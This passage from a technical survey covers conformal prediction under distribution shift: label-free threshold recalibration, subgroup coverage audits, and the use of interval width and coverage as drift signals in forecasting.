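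A method without labels therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. It can assume covariate shift or label shift, or that the model's confidence remains accurate. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) extended risk tracking to unlabelled data in *Sequential harmful shift detection without labels*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the false-alarm guarantees of such methods depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, and detection usually takes many samples. If the model becomes overconfident after a shift, the imputed labels can hide its errors.

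### Recalibrating from confidence

*Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) uses changes in a classifier's confidence to choose a new threshold. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, and the least confident 10% of new images have a top-label probability below 0.35. If only 4% of the labelled calibration images fall below 0.35, the method chooses the threshold that gives 96% coverage on the calibration images. It makes a second estimate from the high-confidence end of the distribution and uses whichever estimate gives larger sets.

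The method assumes that a fall in confidence indicates how far the true labels' scores have moved, so it would fail under a shift that left confidence unchanged. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that the low-confidence estimate works in a simple two-class model where a misleading feature becomes more or less closely related to the label. In their experiments with a 90% target, the method closed most of the coverage gap for LAC on several natural shifts of ImageNet and on images of new animal breeds. The high-confidence estimate failed on a network that was very confident about almost every image, because the estimate's cut-off was close to 1.

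They also found that scores with smaller prediction sets tend to lose more coverage. With thresholds set on ordinary photographs and a 90% target, APS covered 64% of ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. LAC and RAPS, which give smaller sets, covered 38%. An operator who chooses a score for its small sets on the original data may therefore be choosing the one that loses the most coverage under shift.

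### Scaling by entropy

*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes entropy-scaled conformal prediction (ECP), which uses the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities to decide how much to lower the LAC probability cut-off. For a 90% coverage target, ECP finds the 90th percentile of entropy among the new inputs and divides the cut-off by this number or by its square. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the percentile is 2 nats, the new cut-off is 0.1 or 0.05. Percentiles below 1 leave the cut-off unchanged, so sets never shrink. A variant, EACP, also updates the network on the new inputs to reduce the entropy of its outputs.

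The table shows coverage and average set size with the squared version. All rows use ResNet-50 except the satellite images.

| Images | Original threshold | ECP | EACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 81%, 2.5 | 91%, 7.6 | 91%, 8.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 50%, 3.4 | 72%, 23.3 | 80%, 16.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 3%, 3.4 | 27%, 15.1 | 30%, 10.1 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 84%, 3.9 | 88%, 5.5 | 89%, 5.6 |
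| RxRx1 (cells) | 84%, 82 | 90%, 137 | 93%, 177 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 87%, 6.2 | 96%, 15.3 | 94%, 16.4 |

ECP has no coverage guarantee. It assumes that entropy rises as the true label's probability falls, which was roughly true on most of these datasets but not on ImageNet-A. Coverage with the original threshold was far worse on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R, yet ECP enlarged the sets less. ResNet-50 was apparently so confident in its wrong answers on many ImageNet-A photographs that entropy was too low to reflect the drop in coverage.

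### Bounds from optimal transport

Correia and Louizos bound the coverage gap averaged over all possible targets from 0% to 100%:

average coverage gap ≤ ∫ p_old(s) · |F_old(s) − F_new(s)| ds

Here p_old is the density of the old true-label scores, and F_old and F_new are the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. A looser version uses the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

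Computing F_new requires labels, but a classifier scores every possible label. The true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these scores, so F_new lies between two distributions that an operator can compute without labels. At a given threshold, coverage is at least the share of sets containing every label and at most the share of non-empty sets. If 2% of sets contain every label and 5% are empty, coverage is between 2% and 95%. This range requires no assumption about the shift, but it is too wide to be very useful.

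Correia and Louizos tighten the bound by choosing weights for the calibration examples that minimize it. They also try a narrower range, replacing the lowest score with that of a label drawn from the model's own probabilities, and the highest with that of a label drawn at random. The true scores usually lie between these two distributions, but this isn't guaranteed. The table gives average coverage and set size on ImageNet-C with a 90% target.

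| Method | Mildest corruption | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 78.7%, 2.7 | 29.8%, 3.3 |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 84.0%, 5.3 | 48.2%, 29 |
| ECP | 96.6%, 42 | 86.1%, 282 |
| Transport weights, widest range | 92.7%, 18 | 74.7%, 151 |
| Transport weights, narrower range | 94.8%, 29 | 84.0%, 266 |
| Threshold from true labels | 89.8%, 11 | 89.7%, 339 |

The transport weights recovered most of the lost coverage, but coverage still fell short of the target under the most severe corruption. Under the mildest corruption, the weights made sets larger than necessary. Correia and Louizos warn that with little or no shift, the original calibration data may give better coverage than the weighted data, and they advise checking for a shift before applying the weights.

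When the class frequencies also changed, ECP's coverage under the most severe corruption fell to 31.2% and its sets shrank to 4.1 labels, while the transport weights did about as well as before. The size of this drop is puzzling. ECP depends only on the entropy of each image's probabilities, and the images were apparently no easier, since coverage and set size with the original threshold hardly changed. On iWildCam, ECP still covered 88.6% after a similar change. Repeating the experiment would be worthwhile before concluding that ECP always fails under label shift.

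### Pseudo-calibration

Pseudo-calibration treats the classifier's top label for each new input as if it were true and calibrates on these labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* proves that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − γρ

where L is the average ramp loss on the original data. This loss is 0 if the true class's raw output is at least one unit above every other class's, and rises to 1 if it is not above them at all. The last term limits the effect of the shift, with ρ for how far the inputs in each class have moved and γ for how quickly the model's margins can change as inputs move. With an 80% target, a ramp loss of 0.08 and a shift term of 0.12, coverage is at least 60%. The bound also assumes that class frequencies have not changed. An operator without labels cannot verify that assumption or the value of ρ.

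With the score used in the paper, the sets contain one label or none, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. At an 80% target, the average set size is about 0.8 labels under any shift, so size gives no warning. A "source-tuned" version does better by giving random labels to inputs with high entropy, which raises the threshold. It uses the original labelled data to decide how much entropy counts as high. The table gives coverage on noisy images with an 80% target.

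| Images and noise level | Original threshold | Top labels as truth | Source-tuned | ECP | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), 2.0 | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% | 61.7% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% | 38.6% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.7 | 56.0% | 26.4% | 86.1% | 84.2% | 79.7% |

Simple pseudo-calibration made coverage much worse on CIFAR-100. The source-tuned version came close to the target on CIFAR-10, where ECP failed, but ECP did better on the digits. On mildly noisy CIFAR-100 images, both methods exceeded the target coverage, and the source-tuned sets averaged 15.2 labels when 5.8 would have been enough. An operator without labels could not have known which method to trust on which dataset.

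### A repaired threshold as an alarm

An operator who repairs a threshold can still detect the shift by recording how far the threshold moves. In the example of Yilmaz and Heckel's method, the error level for recalibration dropped from 10% to 4%. With 10,000 calibration images and 1,000 new ones, the low-confidence estimate of this level would vary by about one percentage point without any shift. A value of 9% would be unremarkable, but 4% would be strong evidence that the classifier had become less confident. The operator can also track shift by recording the factor by which ECP divides the cut-off. With EACP, the operator should compute this factor from the original network, because EACP's updates are designed to reduce entropy.

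Like other signals that use no labels, these movements cannot show whether coverage has fallen, so after a large one the operator should probably collect labels before deciding whether to retrain the model.

These methods choose a threshold that makes estimated coverage equal the target. The estimate after repair therefore doesn't measure true coverage, and a dashboard showing it would display the target whatever the true coverage was. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the strongest noise, simple pseudo-calibration set its threshold to cover about 80% of the classifier's own top labels, but the sets contained only 29% of the true labels. True labels for a random sample of 20 inputs would almost always be enough to distinguish 29% coverage from 80%.

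## Audits of coverage by subgroup

An operator who has true labels for a random sample can still miss a serious failure by checking only overall coverage. Suppose a model's prediction sets cover 90% of cases in each of two groups, and the larger group makes up 95% of the population. After a shift, the sets cover 92% of cases in the larger group and 52% in the smaller one. Overall coverage is still 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%.

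With 1,000 labelled cases, about 50 come from the smaller group. If that group's coverage were still 90%, its measured coverage would have a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points. A measured coverage of 52% is nine standard errors too low, so an operator who computed coverage separately for each group would almost certainly notice the drop. But a fall to 85% is only 1.2 standard errors. Detecting that reliably takes about 400 labels from the smaller group, and a random sample would need 8,000 cases to supply them. If the operator can recognise the group's members from the inputs, labelling extra cases from that group alone requires far fewer labels.

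### Why no method can cover every group

Vovk showed that no method can guarantee coverage at every input and still produce useful sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a method calibrated on 1,000 patients guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. For any patient and any diagnosis, however implausible, we can construct a second population identical to the first except that one case in a million is an exact copy of that patient with that diagnosis.

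If inputs vary continuously, only the copies in the second population match the patient exactly, and they all have the absurd diagnosis. The guarantee therefore requires the patient's prediction set to include that diagnosis with probability at least 90%. But a calibration set of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of containing a copy, so the method almost always receives the same data from both populations. It must therefore include the absurd diagnosis at least 89.9% of the time in the original population too. The copies can be made arbitrarily rare, which raises this bound to 90%. For a numerical outcome, the same reasoning implies that the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

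A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, including groups nobody has thought of. Overall coverage of 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of it. This makes the prediction sets larger for everyone. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, the half-width rises from 1.645 to 2.81.

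### Calibrating by group

Mondrian conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group that the operator defines in advance, using only that group's calibration examples. The groups can depend on the input, the label or both, but they cannot overlap. Coverage then holds within each group, and still holds if only the groups' proportions change. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a coverage guarantee for the same kind of shift. Neither method guarantees coverage for a group whose own cases have changed, so Mondrian calibration before the shift would not have prevented the fall to 52%.

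Calibrating each subgroup separately works poorly when groups are small. With a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite threshold. With 50 examples, the group's true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 1,000 examples.

A more flexible approach comes from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. They start from the fact that coverage equals 1 − α at every input exactly when

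average of f(X) · (hit − (1 − α)) = 0

for every function f, where "hit" is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. Since no useful method can achieve this for every f, they require it only for a chosen family. If the family contains only constants, the result is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the result is coverage within that group, and the groups may overlap. If f is any nonnegative function, the result is coverage after a covariate shift that makes each input more common in proportion to f. Guaranteeing coverage for infants is therefore the same as guaranteeing it after a move to a hospital that treats only infants, as long as the relation between scans and diagnoses stays the same.

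For groups, their method fits a threshold that adds up one adjustment for each group an input belongs to. Coverage in each group is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) · the group's share of the population)

With 1,000 calibration examples and two groups, coverage for a group with a 5% share may exceed the target by up to 4 percentage points. With twenty groups, the limit rises to 40 points. Coverage can't exceed a 90% target by more than 10 points, so this limit has no effect, and the sets for small groups could be much larger than necessary. A randomised version gives exactly the target coverage.

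These guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for a single calibration set and all groups at once, but it allows coverage to fall below target by an amount inversely proportional to a group's share of the data. A 5% group may therefore fall four times as far below target as a 20% group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on labels as well as inputs. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per group.

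### Coverage where the classifier is unreliable

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* measures coverage separately for inputs on which a classifier is often wrong. For each test image, the researchers found the 50 most similar images in a separate labelled sample of 5,000 and recorded the share of those 50 that the classifier got right. They then sorted the test images into three groups by this share.

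In one experiment, 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs had severely reduced contrast. To test a real difference between hospitals, the researchers trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital and tested it on a mix with 10% from another. The table gives results for standard conformal prediction with a 90% target and 2,000 calibration labels from the mixed population.

| Share of similar images classified correctly | CIFAR-10 coverage | CIFAR-10 set size | Tumour coverage | Tumour set size |
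|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 | 45.8% | 3.55 | 24.1% | 1.13 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 88.6% | 3.89 | 67.7% | 1.47 |
| Above 0.67 | 95.0% | 1.48 | 92.3% | below 1.04 |
| All images | 90.0% | 1.93 | 90.1% | 1.04 |

With only 200 calibration labels, coverage in the least reliable CIFAR-10 group was 48.9%. The averages imply that this group contained about 9% of the photographs, and the corresponding tumour group at most about 3% of the tissue images.

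Overall coverage was 90% by construction, because the calibration labels came from the mixed population. Recalibrating after a shift can therefore restore average coverage while leaving one group's coverage far below 90%. Coverage in the least reliable group was lowest when few images were corrupted. With 500 calibration labels, raising the share of low-contrast images from 10% to 40% increased that group's coverage from 44% to 77%, because difficult images then had more influence on the threshold.

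Not all of the gap is due to the shift. Sorting images by how often the classifier is right would produce a group with low coverage in almost any population. The experiments include no unshifted result for comparison, because at least 10% of the images were shifted in each one. The researchers also chose the mix of hospitals and did not report coverage for each hospital.

Their remedy is to train an audit model on some of the new labels to predict whether the classifier is right about each input. One version uses these predictions to revise the classifier's probabilities before calibration. In the least reliable CIFAR-10 group, it raised coverage to 88.8%, but the sets there averaged 8.3 of the ten labels, and the average set size over all images grew from 1.93 to 3.53. On the tumour images, it raised coverage to 89.7% with sets averaging 1.32 labels, and the overall average did not grow.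 That task has two possible labels, so an image the classifier probably got wrong probably has the other label.

### Gaps inside calibrated groups

Equal coverage between two groups can also hide a failure within one of them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted people's occupations from short biographies, using Mondrian calibration with separate thresholds for women and men. Within one occupation, coverage still differed between the two by 16.1 percentage points. The data were split at random, so the gap arose without distribution shift.

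Their method, Tilted Mondrian, adjusts the nonconformity scores within each occupation. It raises them for the gender with higher coverage and lowers them for the other, then recalibrates each gender separately so that the original guarantee still holds. This reduced the largest gap from 16.1 points to 9.0 and changed the average set size by only about 0.01 labels. In two tasks based on US census surveys, with education levels in place of occupations, the largest gap fell from 3.7 points to 1.4 and from 3.3 to 2.4. The gap rose from 1.0 to 1.3 on a survey of how people spend their time.

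Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on such improvements. Women's overall coverage stays fixed, so raising their coverage in one occupation requires lowering it in others. Suppose 10% of women work in an occupation where their coverage is lower than men's, and 40% work in occupations where it is higher. If no advantaged group may lose more than 1 point, a 1-point loss for the 40% allows a 4-point gain for the 10%. Men in the same occupation as the 10% can also lose 1 point, so the gap there can shrink by at most 5 points.

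### Whether set size identifies the failing group

In both experiments with unreliable classifiers, the group with the lowest coverage had smaller sets than the middle group. An operator who used set size to decide where to collect labels would have started with the wrong group. On CIFAR-10, large sets at least separated the two less reliable groups from the rest. On the tumour images, the sets averaged 1.13 labels, which would suggest near certainty, but only 24% of them contained the correct label.

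Comparing a group's set size with its own past is safer. Suppose the average set size in a group that makes up 5% of inputs grows from 1.2 labels to 2.2. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the overall average rises by only 0.05, which is easy to overlook when the standard error is 0.03. Among the group's 50 inputs, the standard error is about 0.14, so a rise of one label is clear. This comparison doesn't require true labels, but it still misses cases where the model is confident but wrong.

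A group's average set size can also change because its composition has changed. Suppose group A's sets average 1.2 labels in easy occupations and 3.0 in hard ones, and group B's average 1.1 and 2.8. Group A's sets are larger in both, but if 80% of group A and only 20% of group B work in easy occupations, group A's overall average is smaller (1.56 versus 2.46). Gao and colleagues found many such reversals in real data. When they reweighted women and men to have similar distributions of model outputs, the number of reversals in the biographies fell from 20 to 2. An operator could use similar weights to check whether a change in a group's set size is due only to its composition.

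### Equal coverage and unequal set sizes

Equalising coverage usually makes set sizes less equal. In the earlier forecaster example, 10% of cases are difficult, with errors twice as large as those of routine cases. A single half-width of about 1.81 covers 93% of routine cases and 63% of difficult ones. Mondrian calibration covers 90% of both, but with half-widths of 1.645 for routine cases and 3.29 for difficult ones. If most of the difficult cases belong to one demographic group, its members now get much less informative forecasts.

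*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports pre-registered randomised trials of how prediction sets affect people's decisions. Participants completed three classification tasks, either unaided or with prediction sets based on a single threshold, on Mondrian calibration, or on a method that controls average set size. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues measured how much each group's accuracy improved over unaided decisions, and defined disparate impact as the largest difference in improvement between groups.

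Prediction sets helped some groups more than others, and sets with equal coverage across groups increased the disparity. The researchers argue that people's accuracy depends more on set size than on coverage, so the group with smaller sets benefits more. They recommend equalising set sizes instead. Their argument is strong when people choose a single answer from the set, but weaker when the set itself has to contain the truth, for example when a clinic uses it to rule out diagnoses.

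The choice between equal set sizes and equal coverage also affects monitoring. If an operator equalises set sizes, coverage will differ between groups even without a shift, so each group needs its own coverage baseline. If the operator instead keeps recalibrating each group to 90% coverage, they can detect deterioration by recording each group's threshold and set size.

### Choosing groups and allowing for many comparisons

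An audit can find a failure only in the groups it examines. Groups worth examining include those for whom errors would be especially harmful and those that a shift could plausibly affect without affecting others, such as patients scanned on a new machine. Combining characteristics soon leaves few labelled cases in each group. Ten age bands, five scanners and two sexes make 100 groups, so 1,000 labelled cases average only ten per group.

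Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With twenty separate groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% equally between the groups keeps the total at or below 5%, but each group needs stronger evidence. With 50 labels per group and a 90% target, the test would flag a group only if it had at least 13 misses, which is a measured coverage of 74% or less. The test would almost always detect a fall in true coverage to 52%, but it would detect a fall to 85% only about 3% of the time.

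Choosing a group after seeing the results is a less obvious form of multiple comparison. If twenty groups each have a true coverage of 90% and 50 labels, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 82%. The operator should check that group again on fresh labels before acting. Audited conformal prediction avoids this problem by using some of the new labels to train the audit model and the rest to calibrate. But its guarantee for inputs that are actually unreliable weakens when the audit model puts inputs in the wrong group, particularly if the unreliable group is small. At a 90% target, if that group is 5% of the population and the model misclassifies 2% of all inputs, the guaranteed coverage for the group is 46%.

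## Forecasting records and interval width as a drift signal

Unlike most audits, forecasting records preserve the order of events. A company that forecasts tomorrow's electricity price learns the true price a day later and can then measure coverage. The shifts in these records are also real rather than constructed. Forecasting is therefore probably the best natural test of interval width as a warning of drift.

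Researchers run this test by replaying a past record in order, letting each method use only the data available at the time. A long record contains thousands of forecasts but very few major breaks. If an alarm caught all three breaks in a record, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Researchers also know when the breaks happened and often choose a record because it contains one, whereas an operator watching a live series has to decide which of many movements is a break.

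### Stocks, an election and an epidemic

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on stock volatility, defined as the square of the daily return. They fitted GARCH(1,1), a standard volatility model, to the latest 1,250 trading days and aimed for 90% coverage. They examined 12 stocks and presented four on which a fixed error level had clearly failed. One was the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility the fixed level failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage for all four stocks, measured over 500-day windows, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

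They plot coverage rather than width, but the behavior of width can be inferred from the score, which divides each error by the forecast. With a fixed threshold, doubling the forecast doubles the upper end of the interval. Suppose GARCH gives a weight of 0.10 to yesterday's squared return, 0.85 to yesterday's forecast and 0.05 to the long-run average. If a stock that usually moves by 1% a day falls by 5%, the next day's interval is 3.4 times as wide as usual. If ordinary days follow, the excess width halves about every four days. Width therefore reacts within a day, but to isolated shocks as well as to the start of a crisis. For Fannie Mae, any such widening was too small to maintain coverage.

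The second test used votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. Gibbs and Candès applied conformalized quantile regression, which *The Washington Post* had used on election night. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and at random within each zone. Coverage with a fixed error level dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI kept it near 90%. The votes are real, but Gibbs and Candès chose the order of the counties, so this test is closer to a constructed shift than the stock records are.

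In their later work on DtACI, Gibbs and Candès forecast COVID-19 cases a week ahead in US counties. They show results for four large urban counties, each with several waves of infection. With a fixed error level, coverage swung widely in some of these counties and stayed off target in others. DtACI corrected both problems.

Width would be a poor signal in the COVID-19 study because the score divides the forecast's error by the error of assuming no change from the previous week. Suppose a county had 100 cases last week and the forecast is 120. A threshold of 0.5 gives an interval of 113 to 140, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 111 to 300. At a threshold of 1 or more, the set has no upper limit. At any threshold below 1, the interval shrinks towards zero width as the forecast approaches last week's figure, however uncertain the epidemic is, so width can be almost meaningless even when the score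 works well for coverage.

### Electricity prices

*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran et al., 2022) forecasts hourly French electricity prices for 2019, using data from 2016 onwards. Prices averaged about €40 per megawatt-hour in 2019 but had reached €800 in autumn 2016. Split conformal prediction with a 90% target covered more than 90% of prices, especially without updates to the model and calibration data. The paper attributes the difference to price peaks, which the updated version gradually dropped from its data. Wide intervals in 2019 therefore partly reflected earlier peaks. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) gave the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage. The data end before the pandemic, so they provide no evidence about interval width in 2020.

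Zaffran and colleagues also simulated forecast errors with a correlation of 0.99 between consecutive steps and no distribution shift. Over 500 steps, intervals with a fixed error level covered only 72.6% of outcomes, with many misses in a row. ACI covered 90% or 92%, depending on its step size. 500 errors this persistent provide about as much information about their average as three independent errors, so a long run of misses is weaker evidence of drift than it would be with independent errors.

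### EnbPI and solar power

EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals, comes from Xu and Xie (2020), in *Conformal prediction for time series*. It works as follows:

1. Train several models, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data.
2. For each training point, average the predictions of the models that did not train on it, and record the error.
3. Forecast new values with the average of all the models, and use quantiles of the recorded errors to set the ends of the interval.
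4. As outcomes arrive, replace the oldest errors with new ones, without retraining the models.

*Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) explains that the guarantee is approximate and assumes that the errors keep the same distribution and that dependence between them fades quickly enough. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the period just after the error distribution changes, when an operator would most want to rely on interval width.

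Xu and Xie tested EnbPI on hourly solar radiation in Atlanta in 2018, excluding nighttime hours. The table gives results at a 90% coverage target for models that used only past radiation. Two of the comparison methods, jackknife+-after-bootstrap and QOOB (quantile out-of-bag), do not update their intervals as new outcomes arrive.

| Method | Coverage, first 10% used for training | Width | Coverage, first 28% used for training | Width |
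|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnbPI | 89.3% | 205 | 90.5% | 227 |
| ACI | 82.8% | 179 | 90.9% | 212 |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | 74.7% | 116 | 81.9% | 180 |
| QOOB | 68.4% | 106 | 85.0% | 160 |

The first 10% of the year covers only about five weeks of winter. QOOB's intervals were then about half as wide as EnbPI's but missed three times as often. An operator who judged the methods by width alone would have chosen the one with the worst coverage.

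In another experiment, Xu and Xie trained separate models for midday and for the other daytime hours. EnbPI's intervals were about 388 wide from 11:00 to 14:00 and 254 wide at 9:00, 10:00, 16:00 and 17:00. This difference recurs every day and is not caused by drift. Average coverage at each hour was between 85% and 90%, but coverage over 30-day windows was poorer around August. Xu and Xie suspect that the relation between the inputs and radiation had changed. Each window contained at most 30 forecasts for each hour of the day, so even with independent errors, a window's coverage at each hour would have a standard error of at least 5.5 percentage points.

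### How quickly width responds

EnbPI's intervals widen only as errors from after the shift replace older ones. The table shows the average path for a forecaster that keeps the latest 1,000 errors when the noise doubles, as in the earlier ACI example.

| Forecasts since the shift | Half-width | Increase in width | Current miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 0% | 41% |
| 100 | 1.81 | 10% | 37% |
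| 250 | 2.10 | 28% | 29% |
| 500 | 2.62 | 59% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 3.29 | 100% | 10% |

After 100 forecasts, the intervals are only 10% wider, but coverage since the shift is about 61%. Coverage is therefore a much faster signal here, provided outcomes arrive promptly. ACI with a step size of 0.005 widens the intervals faster, taking 86 forecasts instead of nearly 500 to reach a half-width of about 2.6. Neither method can widen its intervals before a break unless the score uses inputs that change first.

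Width has a clearer advantage over coverage when the forecast horizon is long. If a company forecasts demand 60 days ahead with a score that adapts to the inputs, it sees the new width today but must wait 60 days to check coverage.

In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) tested online conformal methods on two price records. One is a series of electricity prices with frequent, irregular changes, and the other has 3,000 daily prices of the insurer AIG from before 15 September 2008 and 3,000 from after. When the data changed, the existing online methods' coverage dropped sharply and their intervals widened substantially, and both then recovered gradually.

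The plots show averages over the latest 250 steps. A brief jump can remain visible for that long, so readers can't date the recovery precisely. AIG's share price also fell to a small fraction of its former level, so an operator would need to divide the interval width by the price to judge whether forecasts had become relatively less certain.

### The same shift with different widths

Jun and Ohn attribute the slow recovery to old errors. Online methods usually don't recalculate past errors, even after the model has learned from newer data. Their method, RetroAdj, refits the model after every observation and recalculates all the errors in its window of 250 observations. For each point, it uses the prediction of a model fitted without that point. They use kernel ridge regression, which has a formula for these predictions that avoids refitting the model separately for each point.

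In the first simulation, the relation between ten inputs and the outcome changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 observations, while the noise stayed the same. The table gives averages over 50 runs with a 90% coverage target and ordinary ACI updates.

| Method and model | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|
| RetroAdj, kernel ridge regression | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Existing method, local linear rules | 95.8% | 3.86 |
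| Existing method, kernel ridge regression | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Existing method, Mondrian forest | 92.5% | 5.29 |
| Existing method, tree with drift detection | 91.4% | 6.27 |

The shift was the same for every method, but the widest intervals were more than twice as wide as the narrowest. An operator should therefore compare a method's interval width only with that method's earlier widths. The methods in the two kernel ridge rows use the same kind of model, so the difference in their widths (2.89 and 4.13) comes from how they handle past errors.

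The noise alone would require a width of about 2.33. A model that matched the original relation exactly but was never updated would need intervals about 8.8 wide after the change. So even a very large increase in width is not evidence that the outcome has become harder to predict.

On the real records, RetroAdj kept coverage nearly constant with almost no increase in interval width, so neither signal would reveal the shift. An operator could also keep a copy of the original model running and monitor its errors.

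### Four causes of wider intervals

Wider intervals can result from noisier data, a worse model, seasonality, or an adaptation rule that is still reacting to old misses. These causes need different responses, and an operator can often tell them apart with simple checks.

Noisier data and an outdated model can widen prediction intervals by the same amount. With noise of standard deviation 1, adding an independent model error of standard deviation 1.73 requires a half-width of 3.29, the same as doubling the standard deviation of the noise. Retraining could remove the model error but will not help much with noisier data. If the data have become noisier, a simple benchmark, such as predicting that tomorrow will be the same as today, should also become less accurate. If only the deployed model has become less accurate, it is probably out of date.

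EnbPI is vulnerable to this problem because it trains its models only once. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) points out that such models eventually stop describing a process whose dynamics change substantially. Coverage may still look acceptable, as with ACI.

Seasonal widening recurs at about the same time each day or year, but width can lag behind the season. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) criticises EnbPI for treating all its recent errors as one pool, even when some periods are noisier than others. With three months of errors in the pool, the widest intervals would come roughly six weeks after the noisiest part of the year, and an operator could easily mistake them for a new problem.

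When an adaptation rule is still reacting to old misses, intervals are wide and coverage exceeds its target. The existing method with kernel ridge regression shows this pattern, with 95.5% coverage at a 90% target. Jun and Ohn suggest that excessive coverage with very wide intervals may mean that the window contains outdated observations. Unstable coverage or highly variable widths may mean that the window is too short.

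ACI also widens intervals slightly when the data distribution has not changed. Zaffran and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the average increase for exchangeable data is roughly proportional to the step size. For normal errors, a 90% target and a step size of 0.03, their formula gives an increase of about 1.6%. This is too small to be mistaken for serious drift, but an operator who switches to ACI should still start a new baseline.

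### Building an alarm from width

A width alarm needs a seasonal baseline. An operator can divide each width by the median width at the same hour and time of year in earlier years. With the solar widths as a baseline, a width of 420 at noon and one of 275 at 9:00 would both be about 8% above normal. The baseline should cover several years if possible, because an operator with only one year of data can't tell a seasonal change from drift. It should also stay fixed, because updating it could hide slow drift. Medians are safer than means because ACI can return infinite intervals.

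The operator can then apply a change-point test, such as CUSUM, to the logarithm of this ratio. The usual thresholds assume independent observations, but two consecutive EnbPI widths based on 1,000 errors share 999 of them, so the ratio can stay high for a long time by chance. Testing the forecast errors directly removes this overlap but not any persistence in the errors themselves. A conformal test martingale can also raise an alarm because of persistence or seasonality.

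In practice, the operator can instead choose the threshold by replaying a stable part of the record. A threshold that produces no false alarms in two years of replayed data could still average up to 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. To estimate detection delay, the operator can enlarge the forecast errors by 50% from a randomly chosen date onward, rerun the interval method and count the forecasts until the alarm. Repeating this for many dates gives a range of delays, though only for that kind of shift.

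Published comparisons of width don't help much in setting such a threshold. Jun and Ohn, for example, use width to compare the efficiency of methods whose coverage is close to the target, but this comparison doesn't measure how often a width alarm would be wrong. Xu and Xie extend EnbPI to change-point detection and to anomaly detection, with an example of the latter on traffic flow.

### Reading width beside recent coverage

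Interval width is easier to interpret alongside coverage over a short window, although persistent errors make that coverage noisier. The table gives the most likely cause of each combination of width and coverage, after allowing for seasonality.

| | Coverage steady | Coverage falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Width steady** | No important change, or a model that has already adapted | Larger errors that the intervals do not yet reflect, or intervals that never update |
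| **Width rising** | Noisier data or a worse model, with intervals widening enough to compensate | A shift that is outpacing the adaptation |

Steady width with falling coverage is usually the most urgent combination, because users receive intervals that look as precise as before but miss more often. Rising width with steady coverage is less urgent, but the forecasts may soon be too vague to use. If coverage is above its target, earlier misses may explain the extra width.

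A single shift can produce all four combinations. In the example with 1,000 stored errors, coverage over the first 50 forecasts after the noise doubles is about 60%, while the intervals have widened by only 5%. After 250 forecasts, coverage is still only about 70% and the intervals are clearly widening. Near the end of the adjustment, coverage is almost back to normal while width is still rising. Once all the stored errors come from after the shift, coverage and width are both steady again, and the operator can see the change only by comparing the width with its level before the shift.

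## Conformal prediction in working systems

Conformal methods have been studied much less in deployed systems than in experiments. The evidence on deployment comes from live systems, tests that replay archived operational data, and software suppliers' advice. Only a live system can show how many alarms staff receive and what they do about them. A replay can show whether an indicator moved when the model got worse, but nobody had to act on the indicator at the time. Suppliers usually support their advice with a demonstration at most.

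According to the commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, few medical AI models have progressed beyond retrospective development or validation. One exception is COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour whether a hospital patient is about to develop sepsis.

### COMPOSER's rejection rule

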